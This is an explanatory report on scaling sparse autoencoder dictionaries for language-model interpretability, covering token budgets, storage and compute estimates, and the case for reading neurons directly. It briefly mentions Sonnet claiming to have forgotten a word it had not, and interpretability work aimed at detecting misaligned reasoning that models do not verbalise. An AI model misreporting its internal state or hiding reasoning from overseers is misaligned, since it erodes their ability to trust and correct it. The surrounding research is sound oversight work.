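
| Latents | Tokens to convergence, quickest run | Tokens to convergence, slowest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 4,096 | 0.6 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 8,192 | 1.0 billion | 2.3 billion |
| 16,384 | 1.2 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 32,768 | 1.7 billion | 4.0 billion |
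| 65,536 | 2.0 billion | 7.9 billion |

The exponent is 0.23 when comparing only the quickest runs of the largest and smallest dictionaries, 0.52 when comparing only the slowest, and 0.63 when comparing the slowest run of the largest dictionary with the quickest run of the smallest. The last comparison is closest to how people would train in practice, because large dictionaries need lower learning rates. Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which a run still converges shrinks as 1/√n, and that the best rate for convergence is about four times lower than the best rate for compute-optimal training.

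This suggests that much of the exponent comes from the optimiser. If the learning rate has to fall as 1/√n, and a run needs proportionally more updates to cover the same distance, the number of updates grows as n^0.5, and so does the number of tokens at a fixed batch size. This growth doesn't depend on how many examples a latent needs to learn its direction.

The researchers warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates. The difference between the exponents 0.6 and 0.65 is therefore too small to show that the number of tokens needed grows faster with dictionary size for GPT-4 than for GPT-2 small.

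### Why sublinear growth must break

If a dictionary of n latents is trained on T tokens with k latents active per token, the average latent is active k·T/n times. If T grows as n^0.65 and k stays fixed, this number shrinks as n^(−0.35), so the average latent in a dictionary ten times larger is active 55% fewer times. Gao and colleagues conclude that the trend must break at some point, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

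They note that an infinitely wide TopK dictionary with their starting values would need no training, because some random direction would already match any activation almost exactly. This would allow an exponent very slightly below one, but the best random match improves far too slowly with dictionary width to matter. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 16.8 million random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with a typical activation, rising to about 0.25 among a trillion.

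The break is harder to locate. At an exponent of 0.65, cutting the average number of activations to a thousandth would take about 370 million times as many latents. Rare latents should have too few activations at much smaller dictionary sizes. By the frequency rule from the Sonnet dictionaries, the rarest concepts that a dictionary of n latents covers appear about once in n tokens, or T/n times during training on T tokens. For the dictionary of 65,536 latents in the table above, that is between 30,000 and 120,000 times.

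Nobody has shown that a latent needs anything like that many examples, so the exponents probably describe a range where examples were plentiful and training was limited mainly by the number of updates. A much larger dictionary could fall outside this range, and the number of tokens it needs would then have to grow at least roughly in proportion to its size.

### A joint law for latents and sparsity

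For GPT-4 dictionaries trained to convergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the normalized error as a function of the number of latents, n, and the number active on each token, k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k·ln k + β_n·ln n + γ·ln k·ln n) + exp(ζ + η·ln k)

| Constant | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| α | −0.50 |
| β_k | 0.26 |
| β_n | −0.017 |
| γ | −0.042 |
| ζ | −1.32 |
| η | −0.085 |

For k = 32, ln k is 3.466. The second exponential contains no n, so it is a floor that extra latents cannot lower:

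exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466) ≈ 0.20

The first exponential reduces to a power law in n:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466) × n^(−0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466) ≈ 1.49·n^(−0.163)

Quadrupling the dictionary from 32,768 to 131,072 latents cuts the error above the floor by a fifth, from 0.276 to 0.220. The total error falls by only 12%, from about 0.47 to about 0.42.

The constant α sets the overall level of the reducible error. With β_n alone, doubling the number of latents would reduce that error by only about 1%. Most of the benefit of extra latents comes from γ, which multiplies the product of the two logarithms, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once.

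More active latents improve the reconstruction in every dictionary in these experiments. Although β_k is positive, γ outweighs it in any dictionary with more than about 490 latents. Because η is negative, more active latents also lower the floor, by about 6% for each doubling of k.

| Active latents (k) | Exponent of n | Increase in n that halves the error above the floor | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
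| 32 | −0.163 | 71 times | 0.20 |
| 128 | −0.221 | 23 times | 0.18 |
| 512 | −0.279 | 12 times | 0.16 |

The next table gives the total error from the same formula.

| Active latents (k) | 32,768 latents | 131,072 latents | 16.8 million latents (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Under the law, starting from 32,768 latents with 32 active, quadrupling the number of active latents lowers the reconstruction error to 0.39, while quadrupling the dictionary size lowers it only to 0.42.

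The fit covers dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so 131,072 is already at the edge of its range, and 16.8 million is 128 times larger than that. With 32 active latents, the floor makes up two-thirds of the predicted error at 16.8 million. That floor is inferred from how the curve bends among much smaller dictionaries, so a small mistake about the bend would change the prediction a lot. The 16-million-latent run can't show whether the prediction holds. Gao and colleagues plotted its best checkpoint beside the convergence curve, but the run ended short of the required tokens, so any gap could come from an error in the law or from incomplete training.

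The law also applies only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activation. As k approaches that number, reconstruction becomes trivial. For GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the trends began to bend at about 256 active latents and clearly broke at 512, where the error depended much less on dictionary size. At 512, many latents were active on a large share of tokens, and these latents were noticeably less interpretable. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder was partly learning the directions with the most variance, as principal component analysis does.

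### Larger language models need more latents

OpenAI also varied the language model while keeping k at 32, training dictionaries on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned about six orders of magnitude. Dictionaries for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their exponents were worse, so each doubling of the dictionary removed a smaller share of the error.

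A worse exponent matters more than a fixed penalty because the gap widens as the target gets stricter. Halving the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many latents for GPT-4 with 32 active latents, while halving the error for GPT-2 small takes 14 times as many. This comparison only illustrates the size of the effect, because GPT-2 small is not part of the GPT-4 family and the two fits may treat the floor differently.

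Part of the effect may come from holding k fixed at 32. A larger model has longer activation vectors and probably represents more features per token, so 32 latents cover a smaller share of them. Letting k grow with the model would be a fairer test of how many latents a larger model needs. It would also make the exponent of n steeper, if the joint law holds for those models.

Dictionaries with more latents need more tokens to converge. If a larger model requires ten times as many latents to reach the same error, the 0.65 exponent implies about 4.5 times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues do not report whether a dictionary of a given size also takes longer to converge on a larger model.

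### The Gemma 2 schedule

Gemma Scope provides a rough test of these exponents. Its widest dictionaries have 64 times as many latents as its narrowest but were trained on only four times as many tokens, which corresponds to an exponent of one third. An exponent of 0.6 would require 12 times as many tokens, and 0.65 would require 15 times as many. The last two columns below show the budgets that an exponent of 0.6 would require if the budget at one end of the range were exactly right.

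| Latents | Tokens (reported) | If 4 billion is right for the narrowest | If 16 billion is right for the widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 4 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | 6.1 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 65,536 | 8 billion | 9.2 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 14 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | 21 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 32 billion | 11 billion |
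| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 49 billion | 16 billion |

The schedule does not contradict OpenAI's exponent, because Lieberum and colleagues did not aim to train every width to the same degree of convergence. The narrow dictionaries were probably trained on more tokens than they needed to converge. In OpenAI's experiment, dictionaries of 16,384 latents converged within 1.2 to 4.0 billion tokens, so Gemma Scope's 4 billion would have been enough even at the slowest learning rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues found that a dictionary of about 32,000 latents had almost stopped improving after 640 million tokens, less than a tenth of what Gemma Scope used for that width.

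The widest dictionaries may still have stopped early. The one with 524,288 latents is the most doubtful, since it falls short in both columns.

Differences in training make a firmer conclusion difficult. Lieberum and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00007 for every width, whereas under OpenAI's rule the rate for the widest dictionary would have been eight times lower than for the narrowest. They also used smaller batches than OpenAI usually did, so they made 32 times as many updates per billion tokens. If convergence depends mainly on the number of updates, Gemma Scope's dictionaries could have converged on far fewer tokens than OpenAI's. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 small, batch size barely affected the final loss, but it may still affect how many tokens a run needs to reach that loss.

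The reconstruction errors don't clearly show that Gemma Scope's 131,072-latent dictionaries were undertrained. Zaher and colleagues fitted the error at each layer with 50 active latents. The fitted exponent for Gemma 2 was within about 0.03 of OpenAI's 0.181 at five-sixths of the way through the model, the same relative depth at which OpenAI studied GPT-4.

However, the two exponents measure slightly different things. OpenAI's describes only the error above the floor, while Gemma's describes the whole error, because most layers have too few widths to estimate a floor. Between 16,384 and 131,072 latents, OpenAI's GPT-4 law gives an effective exponent of about 0.10 for the whole error, so Gemma's error fell somewhat faster with width than that law predicts. Serious undertraining of the wider dictionaries should have made the error fall more slowly, though differences between the models could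 hide this effect. This check also provides little evidence about dictionaries with half a million or a million latents, which exist at only a few layers.

Other groups' token budgets grow faster with dictionary size than Gemma Scope's. The exponent is one half in the replication script for Llama Scope and just below one in Anthropic's rule for its cross-layer transcoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that each concept needs a fixed number of examples, which implies an exponent of exactly one. Only OpenAI's figures come from measuring when training converged.

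### Where the exponents might come from

The model proposed by Michaud and colleagues, in which feature frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)) and the loss on each feature as m^(−β), can be taken a step further. (This α is not the constant in OpenAI's law.) The best dictionary gives latents to features until one more would help every feature equally. The gain from one more latent is proportional to the feature's frequency times m^(−(1+β)), so the number of latents that a feature receives is proportional to

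(frequency)^(1/(1+β))

Common features get many latents, and the rarest feature in the dictionary gets about one. The total loss then falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of α and β. If this explanation is right for GPT-4, that exponent should be around 0.16 to 0.28.

That range is at least plausible. Michaud and colleagues, in an estimate they call highly speculative, take α from scaling laws for language models, which gives 0.07 or 0.34 depending on the study. For β, they trained autoencoders on points from the surfaces of artificial spheres. With six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and β was only about 0.05. If features like these were common in GPT-4, the autoencoder's error should eventually fall more slowly than OpenAI's law predicts.

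The model has no token budget, but one can be added by assuming, as Templeton and colleagues did, that an autoencoder must see a feature some fixed number of times to learn it. The number of tokens then has to grow in inverse proportion to the frequency of the rarest feature in the dictionary. When α is smaller than β, this gives

T ∝ n^(1+α)

When β is smaller, the rarest feature in the dictionary is more common than it would otherwise be, and the requirement becomes

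T ∝ n^(1+β)

In both cases, the token requirement grows faster than the number of latents. Templeton and colleagues' linear rule is the special case in which α is zero. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.65 are therefore hard to explain by a shortage of examples, which is another reason to suspect that the number of updates was the constraint in OpenAI's experiments.

The definition of convergence could also lower the measured exponent. Under the joint law with 32 active latents, doubling the dictionary from 65,536 to 131,072 latents reduces the error by about 0.026. With a hypothetical tolerance ε of 0.01, a run could count as converged while missing almost 40% of that improvement. Each further doubling reduces the error by less, so with a fixed tolerance a run could miss a growing share of the improvement and still count as converged. The undertrained latents would mostly be the rare ones, which contribute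 least to the loss but are often the reason for training a large dictionary.

Michaud and colleagues also found a few Gemma Scope latents that point in almost the same direction as another. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In a dictionary of 262,144 latents, none of these neighbours activated across more than 250 million tokens. Many of their active counterparts responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether training began to split a continuous feature among several latents, then left some inactive to reduce the number active. But latents can share a feature without being this close together, so searching for such pairs could miss other cases.

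Zaher and colleagues trained every autoencoder in their experiment on artificial surfaces with the same procedure and convergence criterion, which avoids the problem of unequal token budgets. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and the number of dimensions for 23%; exactly flat surfaces left almost no error.

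These results suggest why OpenAI's floor falls as k rises. A sum of k directions lies in a flat space of at most k dimensions, so allowing more active latents adds dimensions that can capture some of a surface's curvature. Michaud and colleagues' model does not explain this effect, or why the exponent of n gets steeper with k, because it places no limit on how many latents can be active at once. Zaher and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, because they kept k at 32 in all their artificial experiments.

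## How much activation data a frontier-scale dictionary would need

The GPT-4 dictionary, which has 16.8 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens, is the largest single-layer run in this comparison with a public token budget. The estimate below therefore starts from that run to work out what a larger dictionary for a current frontier model would need. It depends on the number of latents, how quickly the number of training tokens grows with the number of latents, and how many bytes each activation takes up. All three are uncertain, and the choice of growth rule alone changes the answer by a factor of four.

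### Choosing a dictionary size

The simplest way to choose a target size is to scale up from existing dictionaries. A dictionary of 100 million latents would be six times the size of the one trained on GPT-4 and three times the size of the largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. A dictionary of a billion latents would be 60 and 30 times those sizes, respectively, but only at the bottom of the range that OpenAI suggested for a full map of a frontier model.

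A less arbitrary way to choose a dictionary size is to decide how rare a concept it should cover. A dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to cover concepts mentioned once in a billion tokens, according to Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule. Such a concept would have appeared only about 40 times in the GPT-4 autoencoder's training run.

The full dictionary would have to be larger, because some latents die. It would need 1.08 billion latents if 7% died, as in the GPT-4 dictionary, and 2.9 billion if 65% died, as in the largest Sonnet dictionary. Even then, only about half of the concepts of that rarity would have their own latent.

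Even a billion latents might be far too few to capture all of a model's features. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

### From latents to tokens

If T is the token budget and n the number of latents, scaling up from the GPT-4 run gives

T = 40 billion × (n / 16.8 million)^p

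where p is the growth exponent. OpenAI's measurements of convergence on GPT-4 gave p = 0.65. If every latent needs a fixed number of examples, p = 1.

| Latents | Tokens if p = 0.65 | Tokens if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 40 billion (reported) | 40 billion (reported) |
| 100 million | 130 billion | 240 billion |
| 1 billion | 570 billion | 2.4 trillion |

For the rarest concepts, p = 1 is the safer assumption. With a billion latents, a concept at the threshold appears about 570 times during training if p = 0.65 and 2,400 times if p = 1. Nobody has measured how many examples a latent needs. In the GPT-4 run, latents that did well on classification tasks began to develop at about 600 tokens per latent, so a run that stopped at 570 might end just as its latents become useful.

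Gao and colleagues expected the exponent of 0.65 to stop holding at some size, and a dictionary with a billion latents would be about 10,000 times as large as the ones they used to measure it.

### Why 40 billion is too low a starting point

The GPT-4 run stopped before convergence, so anyone who wants a converged dictionary should start from a higher figure, which OpenAI has not published.

In the GPT-2 small experiments, a dictionary of 65,536 latents took between 2.0 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on the learning rate. Extending this to 16.8 million latents with the GPT-2 exponent of 0.6 gives a rough guess of 56 to 220 billion tokens, or 1.4 to 5.5 times the GPT-4 budget. The upper part of the range is more realistic because large dictionaries need low learning rates. If the token count grows in proportion to dictionary size from there, a billion latents would need 3.3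 to 13 trillion tokens.

This is an extrapolation from a much smaller language model. Larger models need more latents to reach the same error, so the requirement for a frontier model is probably higher.

Convergence may be the wrong aim, and Gao and colleagues themselves would prefer to stop training earlier. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used only 533 tokens per latent. At that ratio, a billion latents would need 533 billion tokens. This is close to the figure for p = 0.65, though a cross-layer transcoder receives activation vectors from every layer for each token.

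### From tokens to bytes

The activation lengths of the leading closed models are secret, so the estimate uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a stand-in and assumes a residual stream of 16,384 dimensions. At two bytes per number, each activation takes 32,768 bytes. Storing 40 billion activations from one site in the model would take 1.3 petabytes, and 2.4 trillion would take 78 petabytes.

The next table starts from a billion latents and changes one assumption at a time.

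| Assumption changed | Tokens | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| None (p = 1, one site) | 2.4 trillion | 78 PB |
| p = 0.65 | 570 billion | 19 PB |
| Starting point raised to estimated convergence | 3.3 to 13 trillion | 110 to 430 PB |
| Tokens per latent as in Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries | 15 trillion | 500 PB |
| 4 bytes per number, as in Gemma Scope | 2.4 trillion | 156 PB |
| Activations twice as long | 2.4 trillion | 156 PB |
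| Four layers | 2.4 trillion | 310 PB |
| Three sites in each of 100 layers | 2.4 trillion | 23,000 PB |

The amount of activation data depends most on the number of sites. Storing activations for 2.4 trillion tokens at one site would take about 70% of the roughly 110 petabytes Google stored for all of Gemma Scope 2, and 300 sites would take more than 200 times as much as the suite did. Extra sites don't require extra text, because one pass through the model produces activations for all of them.

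Ghilardi and colleagues shared a dictionary among neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Doing the same at frontier scale would reduce storage, because a group of four layers needs no more stored activations than a single layer. Nobody has tried this with close to a billion latents.

Saving a smaller set of activations and training on it repeatedly looks less promising. The law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted implies that, with a billion latents, repeats would lose their value about 110 times sooner than with 128,000. A billion latents is far outside the range of their data, but a small saved set would also contain few examples of rare concepts, however often training repeated it.

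### Compute is a bigger obstacle than storage

With activations of length 16,384, a dictionary of a billion latents has about 33 trillion parameters, 81 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Training one such dictionary at one site on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations with dense arithmetic, or 7.8 × 10²⁵ with ideal sparse kernels. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this would be enough to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B on 190 trillion or 32 trillion tokens, respectively.

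If training tokens grow in proportion to latents, a dictionary of 100 million latents takes a hundredth of the compute of a dictionary of one billion, because it has a tenth as many latents and trains on a tenth as many tokens.

These figures fit Templeton and colleagues' view that finding all of Sonnet's features, in all layers, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. They wrote that this "won't be tenable" and that the field needed significantly more efficient algorithms.

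### Exporting activations or training beside the model

For Gemma 2, storing activations made sense because running the language model took more compute than training one dictionary on its activations. At frontier scale, training the dictionary would take more compute than running the model. Running a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token, while training a dictionary with a billion latents takes 40 times as many with ideal sparse kernels and 240 times as many with dense arithmetic. Storing activations would therefore save very little, because generating them afresh for every run would add at most about 2.5% to the training compute.

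For a dictionary as large as the one trained on GPT-4, it is less clear whether storing activations is worthwhile. Running the model takes about a quarter as much compute as training the dictionary densely, but one and a half times as much as ideal sparse training. A group that expected to retrain the dictionary many times could still save a lot of compute by storing the activations.

Training the autoencoder while the model generates activations requires only a temporary buffer instead of petabytes of storage, though the token budget stays the same. A buffer of a million activations would take up 33 gigabytes and hold about seven batches of the size OpenAI usually used.

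The amount of data matters most to outside researchers who want to study a closed model. With exported activations, they could change the dictionary's design and retrain it without asking the company again. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, transferring 1.3 petabytes would take 29 hours, which is practical. Transferring 78 petabytes would take 72 days, and the researchers would also need enough storage and processors to handle the data.

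A company might refuse to export activations even if bandwidth were not a problem, because a single activation reveals how many dimensions the vector has, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both withheld. Large numbers of activations, together with the text that produced them, could also help someone train a model to imitate the original.

The alternative is for the outsiders to run their training code on the company's machines. The activations never leave, but the researchers need permission to choose the text, the site and the settings, and each new experiment uses the company's processors. They also have to settle what they may take away at the end:

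- The finished dictionary for a billion latents would take up 66 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, about a thousandth of the space for 2.4 trillion activations. It would still disclose the activation length.
- A record of which latents were active on each token would not disclose the length. With 32 active latents, four bytes for each latent's number and two for its value, each token takes 192 bytes instead of 32,768.
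- A viewer with example texts, like the one OpenAI released for part of its GPT-4 dictionary, would reveal the least, but outsiders could do little with it beyond reading the examples.

The record of active latents looks like the best compromise for many purposes. It lets outsiders search for concepts and test how latents behave on text they choose. But they could not measure the reconstruction error without the original activations, so they would have to trust the company's figure or run that test on its machines too.

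None of this applies to open models, since anyone with the weights and enough hardware can generate activations. Goodfire did so for its autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, and has since built infrastructure for running standard interpretability techniques on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

### Adding text on a chosen subject

The estimate so far assumes an ordinary sample of training text, in which rare concepts stay rare. Researchers can instead oversample a subject, as Anthropic did in September 2024 with synthetic text about biological weapons. Anthropic presents this as a potential solution to incomplete coverage.

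If researchers collected text in which a concept appears once in a million tokens instead of once in a billion, a dictionary with about a million living latents would be large enough, provided that the frequency rule depends on the autoencoder's training data. At 2,400 tokens per latent, it would need 2.4 billion tokens, or 79 terabytes of activations for one site. Latents and tokens would both fall by a factor of a thousand, so training compute would fall by a factor of a million.

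In that run the concept would appear about 2,400 times. Finding that many mentions in ordinary text would require searching 2.4 trillion tokens, but a keyword search takes far less compute than running a frontier model on the same text. Researchers could also generate the passages with a language model, as Anthropic did, though some latents might then learn the style of the synthetic text instead of its subject.

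The calculation is optimistic because it rests on one experiment, which covered a single topic. Oversampling cannot help if the model barely represents the concept. It also requires researchers to know which concepts they are looking for, when one of the main reasons to train a dictionary is to find concepts they did not specify in advance.

### Cheaper training

Starting from a trained dictionary saves some of the work. When a company finetunes a model it has already studied, the existing dictionary should mostly still fit. For a newly pretrained model, researchers would first have to map the old directions onto the new ones, as Chen and colleagues did between smaller models. A small dictionary could also supply the first latents of a larger one. But this would help mostly with common concepts, and the token budget is so large because of rare ones. A latent for a concept missing from every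 earlier dictionary still has to be learned from examples.

Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues were hopeful about a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each activation to only a few groups of latents. If a dictionary had a thousand groups of a million latents each and used one group per token, the encoder would do about a thousandth of the work, plus whatever the router requires. This would remove the largest use of compute that remains after sparse kernels. Rare concepts would still be rare, so the number of tokens needed might hardly change. Running the language model would then again take up a large share of the total compute, and storing activations could become worthwhile.

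Lowering the token budget itself would require an autoencoder to learn from fewer examples. Templeton and colleagues hoped that the language model's gradients, which indicate how each part of an activation affects the model's output, might help. BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing accuracy after about 6 million tokens, which is encouraging. But the probing tasks concerned fairly common distinctions, so this result is not evidence that a method can learn a one-in-a-billion concept from a few mentions.

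### Reading the model's own neurons

This effort is necessary only if the model's own units are too tangled to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that they mostly are not. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view, partly through a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The essay reinterprets that neuron as a detector of pointed, V-shaped outlines.

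Cammarata explains many apparently mixed neurons as having grown outwards from one concept during training. For example, a language-model neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) had one main job, and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

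Goodfire followed this in November with a more detailed study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. A judge model could use the descriptions to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text. Using the descriptions to simulate neurons' strong activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching them off. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

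Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look like a mixture of unrelated topics, but its output is the same in both cases. The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

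Neurons also seem to be useful in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features for tracing how a model produces an answer. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

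Neurons need no tokens for dictionary training, but describing them still takes data. Tigges and colleagues, for example, compared the text their agents wrote with the strongest activations in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Finding strong activations takes little storage, though, because researchers can run the model over the text once and keep only the strongest examples for each neuron.

### The case for dictionaries

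The number of neurons is fixed when the model is built. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 and frontier models have millions, so they cannot have a separate neuron for each of a billion concepts. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller image models covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. A model must therefore represent most rare concepts through combinations of neurons, so researchers who want a single unit for a rare concept still have a reason to train a dictionary. MLP neurons also cover only part of the model's computation, whereas a residual-stream dictionary includes the output of attention layers.

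Some researchers think Cammarata's argument goes too far. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi points out that the figures for interpretable neurons, 1.7% in 2023 and 90% now, are not directly comparable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now says that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 2023 figure, have one main meaning. That is still a big change, though part of it may come from a different standard.

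Nanda also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, since the neuron might play another role in combination with others. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour. But it gives little reason to prefer dictionaries, which leave part of every activation unexplained and miss an unknown number of concepts.

Templeton and colleagues made a more practical case in 2024. A dictionary has to be trained only once, after which a researcher can often find a relevant latent with one or a few prompts. It can also reveal things nobody thought to look for. When they asked Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, and a latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. Holding this latent at twice its maximum value made Sonnet repeat the word and reply that it could not really forget it. The researchers say they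 might not have predicted that this latent would matter.

They also tried to find such directions without a dictionary, by subtracting the activations for a few negative examples from those for positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. However, they compared dictionaries with simple probes, not with neurons. Neurons also come as a ready-made list that nobody has to specify in advance, so much of this argument now supports them too.

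People are still training dictionaries, and Neuronpedia lists recent ones for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 alongside a collection of MLP neurons. But Anthropic, which trained the largest Sonnet dictionary, has moved away from trying to decompose models completely, the goal that would justify a billion latents. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that the team had shifted substantially over the past year from that goal to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. For this work, a smaller dictionary trained on well-chosen text, or the neurons themselves, would probably be a better use of compute than a general dictionary trained on trillions of tokens.
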